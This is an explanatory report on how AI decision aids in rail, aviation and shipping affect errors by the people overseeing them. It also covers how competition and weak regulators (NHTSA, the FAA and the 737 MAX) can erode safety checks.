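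DB InfraGO, which manages most of Germany's railway tracks, is piloting an assistant that recommends which train should overtake another or change tracks when delays create conflicts. A mathematical optimiser finds the solution, and machine learning speeds it up by supplying starting guesses. *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (Zieger and Richta, 2025) reports that dispatchers often leave the recommendations unused, especially in very stressful situations with many conflicts, when help would be most useful. To follow a recommendation, a dispatcher has to read it in a separate window, find the trains on the main screen, judge the proposal and telephone the signaller.

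DB InfraGO planned to put the advice on the main screen by December 2026 and later to replace the phone calls with digital messages, according to Railway Gazette's *DB InfraGO embraces artifical intelligence to support train dispatchers* (2025). These changes will make it easier for dispatchers to accept both good and bad advice. The railway can take that risk because its signalling equipment blocks unsafe movements whatever the dispatcher accepts, so a bad recommendation will normally delay trains rather than cause a collision. The pilots could not have relied on similar equipment to detect that Hanover was full.

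### How often people catch wrong advice

Hospital studies measure AI's effect on decisions better because they have more participants or more decisions per person. In an Ohio State University experiment, 450 nursing students and 12 nurses each judged ten cases, rating their concern that the patient would soon need emergency care. Accurate AI predictions improved their performance by 50–60%, while the most inaccurate ones worsened it by more than 100% (*How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*, 2025). Some participants also saw notes pointing to the relevant medical data, even when those data contradicted the prediction. The notes made little difference because participants followed the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar.

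An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, tested whether experience protects radiologists from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. The researchers had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so experience helped, but more than half of their ratings were still wrong when the suggestion was.

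Nurses and radiologists do different work from dispatchers, and no airline would buy a tool that was wrong 12 times in 40, but the pilots did about as badly as the radiologists. Only two of the eight pilots who received the Hanover recommendation with no earlier warnings went elsewhere because of traffic. In these tests, people overcame roughly 20% to 45% of the wrong advice. The researchers chose tempting errors, and staff would probably catch more of the obvious ones.

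### The error rate of a person with AI

A short formula combines the AI's errors with the person's:

joint error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)r

Here e is the share of the AI's advice that is wrong, d is the share of wrong advice that the person detects, and r is the share of right advice that the person rejects in favour of a worse decision. The first part of the formula covers wrong advice that gets through, and the second covers right advice that is lost. Alaska's dispatchers turned down two in three of the routes suggested in their first trial, but they may often have chosen another route that was just as safe, and those rejections would not count towards r.

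Suppose an AI gives wrong advice 2% of the time, and the person overseeing it catches 80% of the wrong recommendations but also rejects 1% of the right ones. Out of 10,000 recommendations, 200 are wrong. The person misses 40 of these and rejects 98 of the 9,800 right ones, which makes 138 errors, a joint error rate of 1.38%. If the person catches only 30% of the wrong recommendations, 140 get through and the joint error rate rises to 2.38%. A person who errs 3% of the time when working alone would do better with the AI in both cases.

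The averages don't show what happens in hard cases. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 decisions are hard, and the AI gets 10% of them wrong, while a person working alone would get 6% wrong. With d at 30%, the joint error rate on these cases is 0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.01, or 7.9%.

| Errors in | Person alone | AI, person catches 80% | AI, person catches 30% | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 routine decisions | 240 | 109 | 159 | 100 |
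| 1,000 hard decisions | 60 | 29 | 79 | 100 |
| All 10,000 | 300 | 138 | 238 | 200 |

If an operator's staff caught 30% of the bad advice, total errors would fall from 300 to 238, and the operator could reasonably report a success. But there would be 19 more errors in hard cases and 81 fewer in routine ones. If an error in a hard case does more than about 4.3 times as much harm as a routine error, the AI has made the operation more dangerous. That is quite possible in transport, where many routine errors waste some fuel and hard cases include storms, failed engines and closed airports.

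The table also supports an objection to keeping people in charge of every decision. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* argues that researchers should compare a person using AI with the AI alone, because people often overrule correct advice. In the example, AI alone makes 200 errors. Adding an inattentive reviewer raises the total to 238, because the reviewer stops 60 bad recommendations but overrules 98 good ones. If people reviewed only the hard cases, the total would fall to 179, but someone would have to identify those cases beforehand, and Hanover didn't look like a hard case.

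People who stop checking would probably also reject good advice less often, so r might fall along with d. Someone who accepts everything makes exactly the AI's errors, 2% overall but 10% in hard cases. The overall error rate would then be lower than 2.38%, but the error rate in hard cases would be higher than before.

The formula also assumes that a person who catches wrong advice then decides correctly. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, drops this assumption in a similar model by including the person's own error rate. In the example, if people were wrong in 6% of the hard cases in which they had caught bad advice, their errors would rise only from 79 to about 81.

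It matters more that e and d can change together. In one of the experiments that Tajima used, members of the public predicted the results of speed dates with help from an AI. They followed its predictions about 75% of the time when they believed it was 60% accurate, and 82% when they believed it was 95% accurate. These figures may not carry over to controllers, but a better tool can lead to more errors if it makes people check less. For example, if a supplier halves e from 2% to 1%, d was 80% before and r stays at 1%, the joint error rate rises once d falls below 61%.

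People may also check the AI least in the cases where it errs most. The pilot study's lead author, Zhang, found in experiments with the public on simple tasks that people relied too much on AI, especially when decisions were hard and after repeated use. In the experiments in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people also sought automated help more often on difficult tasks and were more influenced by it. An operator that measures d during an ordinary week may therefore overestimate how much bad advice its staff would catch in a crisis.

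### Do savings use up the attention that safety needs?

AI can save money by letting staff handle each decision faster, but staff need time to catch bad advice. Suppose the dispatchers in the example spend three minutes on each of 10,000 recommendations a year, and the operator cuts this to one minute. The change saves about 333 hours a year, or $20,000 at $60 an hour. If d falls from 80% to 30% as a result, errors rise from 138 to 238, so the operator saves $200 for each extra error.

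Most of those errors may cost less than $200, and the operator's accounts will show a profit in nearly every year. But if one extra error in 25,000 causes a $5 million accident, those accidents alone cancel the whole saving over the long run. At 100 extra errors a year, the operator could expect one such accident in 250 years, so its managers would probably never learn from experience that they had made a bad bargain.

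The opposite view is that AI relieves overworked people and leaves them more attention for what matters. Autopilots have done this on long flights. *Insights into Conflict Detection and Resolution Integration in AI-Enhanced Air Traffic Control* (Pérez-Castán, Albalá Pedrera and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier European project that showed how to automate 80% of controllers' monitoring tasks. In the example, if relief from such work raised d from 50% to 80%, errors would fall from 198 to 138 without any change in the AI.

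Experiments support only part of this view. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025) gave 11 experts and 10 students at a French training school an AI that suggested how to keep aircraft apart. Brain recordings indicated a lower workload when the AI explained its advice with a heat map than when it gave no explanation. But both conditions included AI, and the researchers mainly report workload and willingness to use the tool rather than whether controllers caught more errors. Explanations also barely helped the nurses when the prediction was wrong, which is a reason for caution. A European project on AI for railways and air traffic control may provide better evidence. By September 2025 it had defined 12 test scenarios and 62 measures, including some of workload and trust, according to CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NetWork operation*.

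Spare time alone doesn't make people check. The pilots were under no time pressure when Hamburg closed, yet six of the eight who were given only recommendations still overlooked the traffic. A tool may also give people the least relief when they are busiest. The assistant that Pérez-Castán and colleagues are developing will offer controllers a solution and the reasons for it, but they can assess these only if their workload allows. In a more automated mode, the controller initially gets 30 seconds to consider a manoeuvre before the assistant carries it out, which may be far too little when five other aircraft need instructions.

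Much depends on how the operator uses the time AI saves. Staff may check more carefully if they keep that time, but they gain no time to check if the operator cuts their numbers instead. Daniel Harris, who runs a charter brokerage, said it has three people and that three years ago it would probably have needed eight or ten, according to Aviation International News' *AI in Business Aviation* (2026). A brokerage arranges flights and doesn't operate them, so this needn't endanger anyone. But an airline's control centre that made the same cut would have three people checking work that ten used to do.

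Savings therefore compete with safety when they come from cutting the time people spend checking the AI, but other savings needn't. Alaska's estimated fuel savings came from better routes, so the airline could keep them while giving its dispatchers more time for each flight. The danger is that a company buys a tool to save fuel and later realizes it could also use the tool to cut staff.

### Language models

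Most of the tools described so far are narrow, meaning that each answers one kind of question, such as which train should go first. A large language model, an AI system trained on huge amounts of text, can answer almost any question in fluent prose. In January 2024, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* (2024) predicted that narrow AI would be more useful to aviation for about a decade. Language models reached operators sooner than that. By March 2025, they were beginning to affect ships' captains' decisions, according to Molloy, and in November 2026 charter companies were discussing how far to trust them.

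Matt Liotta of the charter company FlyExclusive told Aviation International News that an AI model asked to complete the words "cleared for runway" will supply a number, while a person would not guess. His solution is to have the model call conventional software, which always calculates the same answer from the same data, and work with the result. Jeff Reis of MyFlight Advisor uses a support vector model, an older and much simpler kind of machine learning that sorts cases into classes, to decide whether a flight should go.

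An operator can measure e fairly easily for a narrow tool by recording its forecasts and counting how many turn out wrong. A language model may get a different question every time, so its error rate on last month's questions may be a poor guide to its accuracy on the next one. It may also give different answers to the same question. *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi, 2026) treats accuracy and consistency as separate requirements for safety-critical work and argues that current language models guarantee neither.

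Consistency has limits as a safeguard, though. The pilots' app would have recommended Hanover every time. Testers can find a repeated error more easily than an occasional one, but only if they think of the right test. A language model might have done better than the app by drawing on general knowledge to point out that other flights would also be diverting. Language models are also improving so quickly that error rates measured a year ago may be higher than today's.

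There is less evidence about whether language models mislead people more than narrow tools do. A language model's fluent, confident prose might make its errors harder to notice. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that had tested it directly. In a randomised trial cited in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, doctors using an advanced language model showed automation bias in their diagnoses when the model was wrong. The trial shows that a language model can mislead professionals, but not that it misleads them more than a narrow tool would.

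Liotta has seen people at work double-check what the model tells them at first, then get "a little bit lazy because it's always right", until a colleague who receives the work finds a mistake. In an office, that colleague often has time to send the work back. But a captain who receives a flawed weather summary may be the last person able to catch the error, and may find it only after take-off.

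## Does competition make transport operators less safe?

An airline that gives its dispatchers three minutes to check each piece of AI advice has higher costs than a rival that allows one minute. Passengers can compare the two airlines' fares but not their checking. If they buy the cheaper ticket, the extra checking loses the first airline money, and its managers may decide that one minute is enough.

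### Why careful managers might rush

In an invented example, two airlines must each decide whether to test a new AI tool for a year or adopt it now. An airline that adopts while its rival is still testing takes $10 million of profit from the rival. Adopting the tool untested also leads to $12 million of expected accident losses, of which the airline pays $4 million and passengers and other people bear $8 million. The table shows what one airline gains or loses.

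| | Rival tests first | Rival adopts now |
|---|---|---|
| Airline tests first | $0 | −$10 million |
| Airline adopts now | +$6 million | −$4 million |

The airline does $6 million better by adopting now, whatever its rival does. The same is true of the rival, so both adopt. Each ends up $4 million worse off than if both had tested, and other people lose $16 million. This can happen even if no manager enjoys risk or misjudges it. An airline that tests alone loses $10 million and doesn't stop its rival from adopting.

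The race would end if each airline had to pay more than $10 million of the $12 million in losses, or if being first were worth less than $4 million. The argument therefore depends on how much an operator gains by being first and what share of the harm it bears, and both vary a great deal across transport.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts put competitive dynamics among the five most severe AI risks of the next five years, but they were rating competition between AI developers and between states, not between airlines.

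### Models of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculated how much safety competitors would give up to be first. In its model, n teams race to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much the team minds losing.

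Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε, at an expected cost of ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

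s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. If μ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance is 80%. If two teams mind losing only half as much, they take every precaution.

Knowing more about the race can make it more dangerous. With two teams and μ = e = 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns its own capability, because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to cut corners. The chance is also 67% if everyone's capability is public, because the leader then cuts corners whenever its rival is close.

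Airlines have less to gain from winning than the teams in the model do, because the first airline to use a route-planning tool doesn't take the whole market. Their enmity (e) is therefore low, and in the model four competitors with μ at 1 take full precautions if e is 0.25 or less. But the model is too optimistic for transport in two ways. It assumes that a disaster wipes out everything the winning team hoped to gain, whereas an airline pays for only part of the harm in a crash. It also counts only the winner's safety, although every airline that adopts a bad tool endangers its own passengers.

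Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates the effects of the prize and the shared harm in a model of three AI companies. The companies get through a critical period of development in 18 months when they race, but would take 69 months under a common limit on research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, removing the prize first closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common limit. If the chance is 25%, it closes 69%. The prize matters less when Gan removes the shared harm first, and averaging the two orders gives 65% and 44%, respectively. These percentages come from an imagined scenario and do not measure the size of either effect in shipping or aviation.

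Gan's more useful result here is that when one company slows down alone, its rivals slow down only partly, so the risk falls much less than under a rule that binds all of them. An airline that believes a year of testing is needed may therefore have good commercial reasons to ask its regulator to require it of all airlines.

Gan also finds that companies would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their discoveries at once. This is compatible with the older model, where information is dangerous because companies learn that a rival is close, which adds to the pressure, without getting the discoveries that would remove the rival's lead. An operator that reads a press release about a competitor's AI pilot project is in the same position. Operators that shared their test results would give each other something closer to the discoveries, and would also find bad tools sooner.

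### A race between people

In these models, everyone calculates perfectly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied how real people choose. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each playing a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved the player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player forward one and a half steps and earned 1.4 points more, whatever the rival did. The game lasted nine rounds on average, but players didn't know when it would end. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, which the two shared if they tied.

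A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 90% group, for example, a winner who had chosen unsafe development in half the rounds had a 45% chance of a setback.

Before seeing the data, the researchers preregistered their predictions that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. But people chose unsafe development about equally often at both risk levels, and a separate test of risk attitudes did not predict their choices. The researchers added the 10% group later.

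The rules may explain why such a high risk deterred so few people, because a player can gain a lot by being slightly less careful than a careful rival. In a nine-round game, a player whose rival always plays safe can win with a single unsafe choice. With a maximum risk of 90%, that choice carries a 10% chance of a setback, but the player can still expect about 99 points, compared with 59 for playing safe and tying. If both players choose unsafe development every time, each can expect only about 7 points.

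After their hypotheses failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 participants. The clearest was that people followed their rivals. When the players were level and a player had last chosen safe development, a rival's unsafe choice multiplied the odds that the player would choose unsafe development next by about 1.8 to 1.9.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, each step a player was ahead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter (p = 0.048). The effect was no longer statistically significant when the analysis left out first-round choices (p = 0.113). For players whose last choice had been unsafe while their rival's was safe, a lead was instead estimated to make another unsafe choice slightly more likely. A new experiment should test the effect before anyone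 bases a policy on it.

A game like this can show that people who aren't especially drawn to risk will copy a rival's risky choice when speed wins a prize. This is relevant to airline managers, who also watch their rivals. But the game can't show that competition caused the unsafe choices, because there was no comparison group without rivals. It also can't show how often an airline would take such risks. Participants risked only points, while airline managers risk other people's lives, their own careers and sometimes prosecution, and engineers and regulators can object to their decisions. A setback in the game hurt only the player who took the risk, so the experiment leaves out the harm to others that makes the problem serious in transport.

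### How an organisation drifts

Airline managers also seldom face a clear choice between a safe option and an unsafe one. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, described how an organisation can become dangerous through many ordinary decisions, none of which looks risky.

Rasmussen pictured daily work as movement within a space bounded by bankruptcy, unmanageable workload and unsafe operation. Managers push the work away from bankruptcy by cutting costs, and staff push it away from overload by finding easier ways to do their jobs. People constantly try small changes and keep those that save money or effort, so the work tends to move towards the limit of safe operation, even though nobody wants it to.

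People often can't see how close they are to an accident. A hazardous operation normally has several layers of protection, so one can fail without causing an accident. Suppose an airline's dispatchers check AI-planned routes quickly because captains will look at them too, and its captains look only briefly because dispatchers have already checked. Each group's decision to save time is reasonable, but the airline has lost most of the protection of two checks and may not find out until the AI makes a serious mistake.

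Rasmussen's main example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. Equipment added to the ship, overloaded trucks and excess passengers had reduced its stability. The company had moved it to a port whose berth required a different docking procedure, and operations managers were pressing crews to work faster. People in separate departments had made these decisions at different times while trying to save money, and none of them could see how the decisions would combine.

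Rasmussen also describes a map of the causes of a truck accident that spilled oil into a drinking-water supply. The driver was going too fast on a narrow, snowy road, but the map traces the causes to the haulage company's schedules, competition and priorities, and to the tank supplier's efforts to cut costs. He adds that competition in the depressed shipping market of the 1980s neutralised insurers and national authorities.

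Adding a safety margin may not stop the drift, because people adapt to it. A ship's officer who trusts an AI collision warning might pass closer to other vessels than before. Rasmussen therefore recommends showing people where the limit is and letting them practise near it. An airline could do this by regularly measuring how much bad advice its dispatchers catch, so that managers can see any decline before there is an accident.

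This account fits many disasters, but Rasmussen arrived at it by studying organisations that had already had one. Other companies may have felt the same pressures for decades and stayed safe. A state railway with no competitors can also drift in the same way if its budget shrinks. To find out whether commercial pressure makes accidents more likely, researchers have to compare many companies, including those that didn't have accidents.

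### What airline accounts show

In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), the economist Nancy Rose compared the number of accidents each airline had in a year with its operating margin the year before, meaning the share of revenue left after operating costs. She studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986, and allowed for the number and length of flights, the airline's experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and changes over time that affected every airline.

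More profitable airlines had fewer accidents. A profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate is imprecise and is statistically significant only at the 10% level. But the link was stronger when Rose compared each airline with itself in better and worse years, so it doesn't arise merely because good managers produce both profits and safety. Rose also used the previous year's margin, which makes it less likely that accidents caused the low profits.

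The effect seems to depend on airline size. Among the smaller airlines, a five-percentage-point drop in margin was associated with roughly 11–15% more accidents. Rose found no clear effect among the largest. The accident data are too limited to establish that the groups differ, so she also studied incidents, which are hazardous events that stop short of serious injury or major damage. Her incident data covered 26 airlines between 1981 and 1986. Among the small airlines, each additional percentage point of margin was associated with 4–8% fewer reported incidents. Among the large airlines, higher profits were associated with more reported incidents, which could mean more danger or more honest reporting.

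Rose measured profit, not competition, and an airline's profits can also fall because of expensive fuel or a recession. The United States provides a more direct test because in 1978 it stopped controlling airlines' fares and routes and let them compete. Rose found no rise in accident risk afterwards. Over the whole period, accident rates fell by about 7% a year for reasons that her other variables don't explain, such as better aircraft. One year's decline was about as large as the decline associated with the 7.6-point increase in margin. Competition could therefore have made airlines somewhat less safe than they would otherwise have been, even as flying became much safer overall.

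Later studies only partly support Rose's result. Savage, in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, reviews a study by Raghavan and Rhoades of 12 major and 18 regional American airlines from 1980 to 2002. They found almost the same pattern as Rose. Low profits were linked to accidents at regional airlines, but not significantly at the majors. Dionne and colleagues studied 120 Canadian airlines and found the reverse for small companies, where higher margins went with more accidents. But small airlines that spent more on maintenance had fewer accidents, and those whose debts exceeded their assets were less safe. A high margin may therefore be a bad sign if the airline earned it by spending too little on maintenance.

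Madsen's study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that airlines were safest when their profits were far above or far below their target, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*. Each 10% deviation from the target, in either direction, went with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident. This suggests that less profitable airlines are not always less safe. One possible explanation is that managers can make up a small shortfall with a few small savings, but not a large one. If so, an airline may be most tempted to cut the time its staff spend checking AI when it needs only a little more profit to reach its target for the year.

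Savage reports that the jet airlines that entered the American market in the early 1980s were not noticeably less safe than established ones, but those that entered in the early 1990s were. He thinks inexperience is a more likely cause than greed, since a new airline may not know how much it needs to do to prevent accidents. An established airline that is new to AI could make the same mistake.

All of these studies concern airlines, and none concerns AI. If the results for small airlines carry over to trucking, low profits might affect safety more there, because trucking has many small companies. But a crash has very different consequences for a trucking company than for an airline.

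### How competition can protect safety

An airline that has a crash loses an aircraft, owes compensation and pays more for insurance. Savage shows that these costs give even a purely selfish airline a reason to maintain a minimum level of safety. Suppose a crash would cost the airline $500 million and a training programme costs $1 million a year. If cancelling the programme would raise the yearly chance of a crash by half a percentage point, the airline would save $1 million but add $2.5 million in expected crash costs, so a selfish manager would keep it. If the chance would rise by only a tenth of a percentage point, the added expected cost would be $0.5 million, and the same manager would cancel it. The minimum level of safety that self-interest supports may therefore be well below what passengers want.

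Customers can raise that floor. People dread plane crashes more than almost any other common danger, and they tend to overestimate how often crashes happen. In American data from 1960 to 1985, an airline that crashed lost about 10–15% of one month's demand. A study in Taiwan found a larger loss, about 22% a month for two and a half months. Some airlines with very bad reputations have had to shrink or close. Employees and insurers also know more than passengers do, and a careless airline may have to pay higher wages and premiums.

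Savage reports that similar airlines in the same region usually have safety records too alike to tell apart statistically, and that their general level of safety is far above the minimum. If competition rewarded only low costs, airlines would either differ in safety, with the most ruthless doing worst, or all fall to the minimum. The findings are therefore good evidence against a race to the bottom in ordinary airline competition. They don't prove that the market keeps airlines safe, because regulators also force every airline to meet the same standards.

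Competition can even lead companies to spend more on AI safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supplier that sells access to a language model to several competing firms. The supplier decides how much to spend on safety training, then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms can pay for further safety training before they compete for customers. Accidents cost the firms money, so a firm with a safer AI has lower costs and can take sales from the others. As a result, firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

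How much operators spend on safety depends on how much accidents cost them. If doubling the training data halves a firm's losses from accidents, a firm whose accidents become four times as expensive will want twice as much training data. But very strong competition can leave firms with too little profit to invest in safety. A supplier of AI tools may also spend too little, because its fees capture only part of the benefit, so an airline that buys a tool can't assume that the supplier has the same reasons to make it safe.

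Tsoy also examined what happens when a regulator sets a minimum level of safety. A minimum below what firms already provide changes nothing. A higher one increases safety investment but reduces profits, and if it is too strict, firms may refuse to use the AI or the supplier may leave the market. That would be bad wherever the AI is safer than the people it would help.

Regulation backfires more directly in an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, which Tsoy discusses. That model has one supplier and one firm, and weak regulation can reduce investment in safety because the two have different interests. For example, one might invest less and rely on a rule that binds the other. The effect doesn't occur in Tsoy's model, which represents competition and bargaining in more detail. It therefore depends on assumptions that nobody has yet tested in transport.

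Tsoy deliberately leaves catastrophic risks out of the model and assumes that regulators enforce their rules perfectly. The example is a travel agency whose chatbot gives bad advice about cancelling a booking. The model therefore fits an airline's customer service better than its flight planning, where a bad decision may have no consequences for the company for years.

The damage that a crash does to the rest of the industry can help or harm safety. In the Taiwanese study, demand for other airlines also fell temporarily by 5%. If the airline that crashed had a fifth of the market, then out of every 100 passengers, it would lose 4.4 (22% of 20) and its competitors would lose 4 (5% of 80). Airlines therefore have a strong shared interest in keeping each other safe, which gives them a reason to support common rules and exchange safety data. But an airline deciding alone whether to drop a safety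 check has no reason to count the 4 passengers that its competitors would lose.

### When each effect is stronger

How soon an operator loses money through carelessness matters as much as how much it loses. The American loss of 10–15% of a month's demand is only about 1% of a year's traffic, and a careless airline may not have a crash for many years. Savage points out that such an airline saves money now and can keep charging the fares of a safe one until passengers find out. A company with frequent minor accidents has less time to benefit. A truck fleet or robotaxi company whose AI causes more collisions may face higher repair bills and insurance premiums within a year.

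For the cost of a crash to encourage prevention, the operator must also expect to still be in business when it has to pay, and to have something left to lose. A company close to bankruptcy may cut spending on prevention to survive the year, knowing that its creditors will bear much of the cost of a later crash. This could explain why Canadian airlines with more debts than assets were less safe. It could also explain why the link between profit and accidents is weaker at large airlines, though Rose suggests that the FAA may inspect large airlines more closely.

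Customers can punish operators only for lapses they notice. Airline passengers hear about crashes, but not about a dispatcher who has stopped checking routes. In cargo shipping, the customer isn't on board, and a company sending containers may care mainly about price if its goods are insured, while the crew bear most of the danger. Insurers could tell careful operators from careless ones if they looked at how a ship's officers use AI, but owners have little reason to volunteer that information.

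Companies also differ in how much they gain by moving quickly. A large airline that might save 1% on fuel with a new route tool gains little by having it six months before its competitors, and a crash could cost it far more than the tool would ever save. Competition is unlikely to make that airline rush. A young company that must launch before its investors' money runs out, or a shipowner bidding for a contract that only one company can win, is much more like the invented airlines at the start of this section.

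Even a large, profitable airline may be tempted to save money by checking AI less, since passengers can't see the change and any extra accident may be decades away. Any fall in demand or rise in insurance premiums would come too late to correct the decision. Someone would have to inspect how airlines check their AI, and have the power to make every competing airline carry out the checks.

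## What happens when oversight is weak?

To stop airlines from cutting their checks on AI, an inspector has to know what to look for, find it in time and be willing to act. Many overseers can't do all of this. Some have too few people or lack the right skills, and some rely on the findings of the company they are supposed to check. Others compete for that company's business, or have their own reasons to want a new system in service quickly. These weaknesses need different remedies, since hiring more engineers does little if the inspector is afraid of losing a customer.

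### Too few people or the wrong skills

In the 2000s, General Motors sold small cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. The company's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. The switch was a simple mechanical part, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, missed the defect for years. In 2007 and 2010, its staff considered investigating why airbags in these cars had not inflated, but decided against it both times.

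In 2007, a Wisconsin state trooper who had examined a fatal crash linked the position of the ignition switch to the failure of the airbags. NHTSA had these findings on file but overlooked them, partly because its staff didn't understand how the airbags worked, according to a 2014 staff report by the House Energy and Commerce Committee. A larger staff with the same knowledge might have missed the link too.

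The agency was also short of staff. The Transportation Department's inspector general, who audits the department's agencies, reported in 2015 that one NHTSA employee did the first screening of consumer complaints, which averaged about 330 a day. In an eight-hour day, that leaves less than 90 seconds for each complaint. Some staff who interpreted the agency's statistical warnings had no training in statistics. In 2023, the inspector general found that the defects office was still missing its own deadlines for investigations.

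NHTSA then lost roughly a quarter of its staff in 2025, including several people dismissed that February from its small office for automated vehicles. Self-certification covers Tesla's driver-assistance software as well as ordinary brakes. Staff losses matter more under this system because the agency does most of its checking after the product is on the road.

Overseeing AI also requires skills that vehicle inspectors didn't need before. If a robotaxi hits a cyclist at dusk, an investigator may have to judge whether the company trained its software on enough cyclists at dusk, and whether a later update fixed the fault or merely hid it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Automated Technologies* (2020) that the Transportation Department had identified many of the skills it would need to oversee automation but hadn't fully assessed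 which of them its staff lacked.

The FAA has similar gaps in its oversight of airlines. In early 2026, the inspector general reported that the FAA office overseeing maintenance at United Airlines was understaffed, and that its inspectors had done some inspections remotely when they should have gone in person. A video call may be enough to check paperwork, but it is a poor way to find out whether dispatchers read the AI's advice before accepting it.

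These audits describe missed work but not the accidents that followed from it. Better evidence that inspectors prevent harm comes from outside transport. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that California had randomly chosen for inspection with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces, and the researchers found no sign that jobs or sales suffered. An AI system's faults are harder to see than a missing guard on a saw, so an inspector without the right training would probably prevent less harm.

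### Boeing and the 737 MAX

A regulator with too few engineers can rely on the manufacturer's engineers to do some of its work. The FAA has done this for decades, and the Boeing 737 MAX is the best-documented case of how this can fail. The plane's flight-control software followed fixed rules and did not use machine learning, so the case is evidence about institutions rather than AI.

In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its most popular jet with engines that burned about 15% less fuel. The following July, American Airlines, a long-standing Boeing customer, announced an order for 260 Airbus jets. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, but within weeks it decided to put new engines on the 737, a design that first flew in 1967. A new aircraft would have taken years longer.

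Airlines would save money if their 737 pilots could fly the 737 MAX without simulator training. The House Transportation Committee, in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), reported that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required that training. Such a requirement would therefore have cost Boeing $100 million for every 100 aircraft it sold to Southwest alone.

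The new engines were larger and sat further forward, so in some steep manoeuvres the nose tended to rise too easily. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The first version acted only at high speed, and only if two different kinds of sensor showed that it was needed. Boeing later extended it to low speeds, raised the limit on each stabiliser movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and made it rely on a single sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, the software could repeatedly push the nose down when there was no need.

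The FAA knew much less than Boeing did about MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software. It divided the approval work into 87 certification plans and at first delegated 28 of them to Boeing employees acting on its behalf. By late 2016, those employees were responsible for 79 of 91 plans. The FAA office supervising them had just over 40 people for about 1,500 Boeing employees. In *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes* (2021), the inspector general concluded that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

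Boeing had some of the information that the FAA lacked. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. The safety analysis was based on a response time of about four seconds. According to the House committee, four of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this test, but none of them told the agency. In a 2016 company survey of employees in this role, 39% of respondents said they felt undue pressure. That same year, Boeing asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed didn't know that MCAS had become more powerful, and the FAA didn't require simulator training.

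In October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia after a faulty sensor triggered the MCAS flight-control software, killing 189 people. FAA analysts then calculated that, without a correction, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency reminded pilots of the emergency procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. Less than five months after the first crash, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in the same way, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after most other countries had done so.

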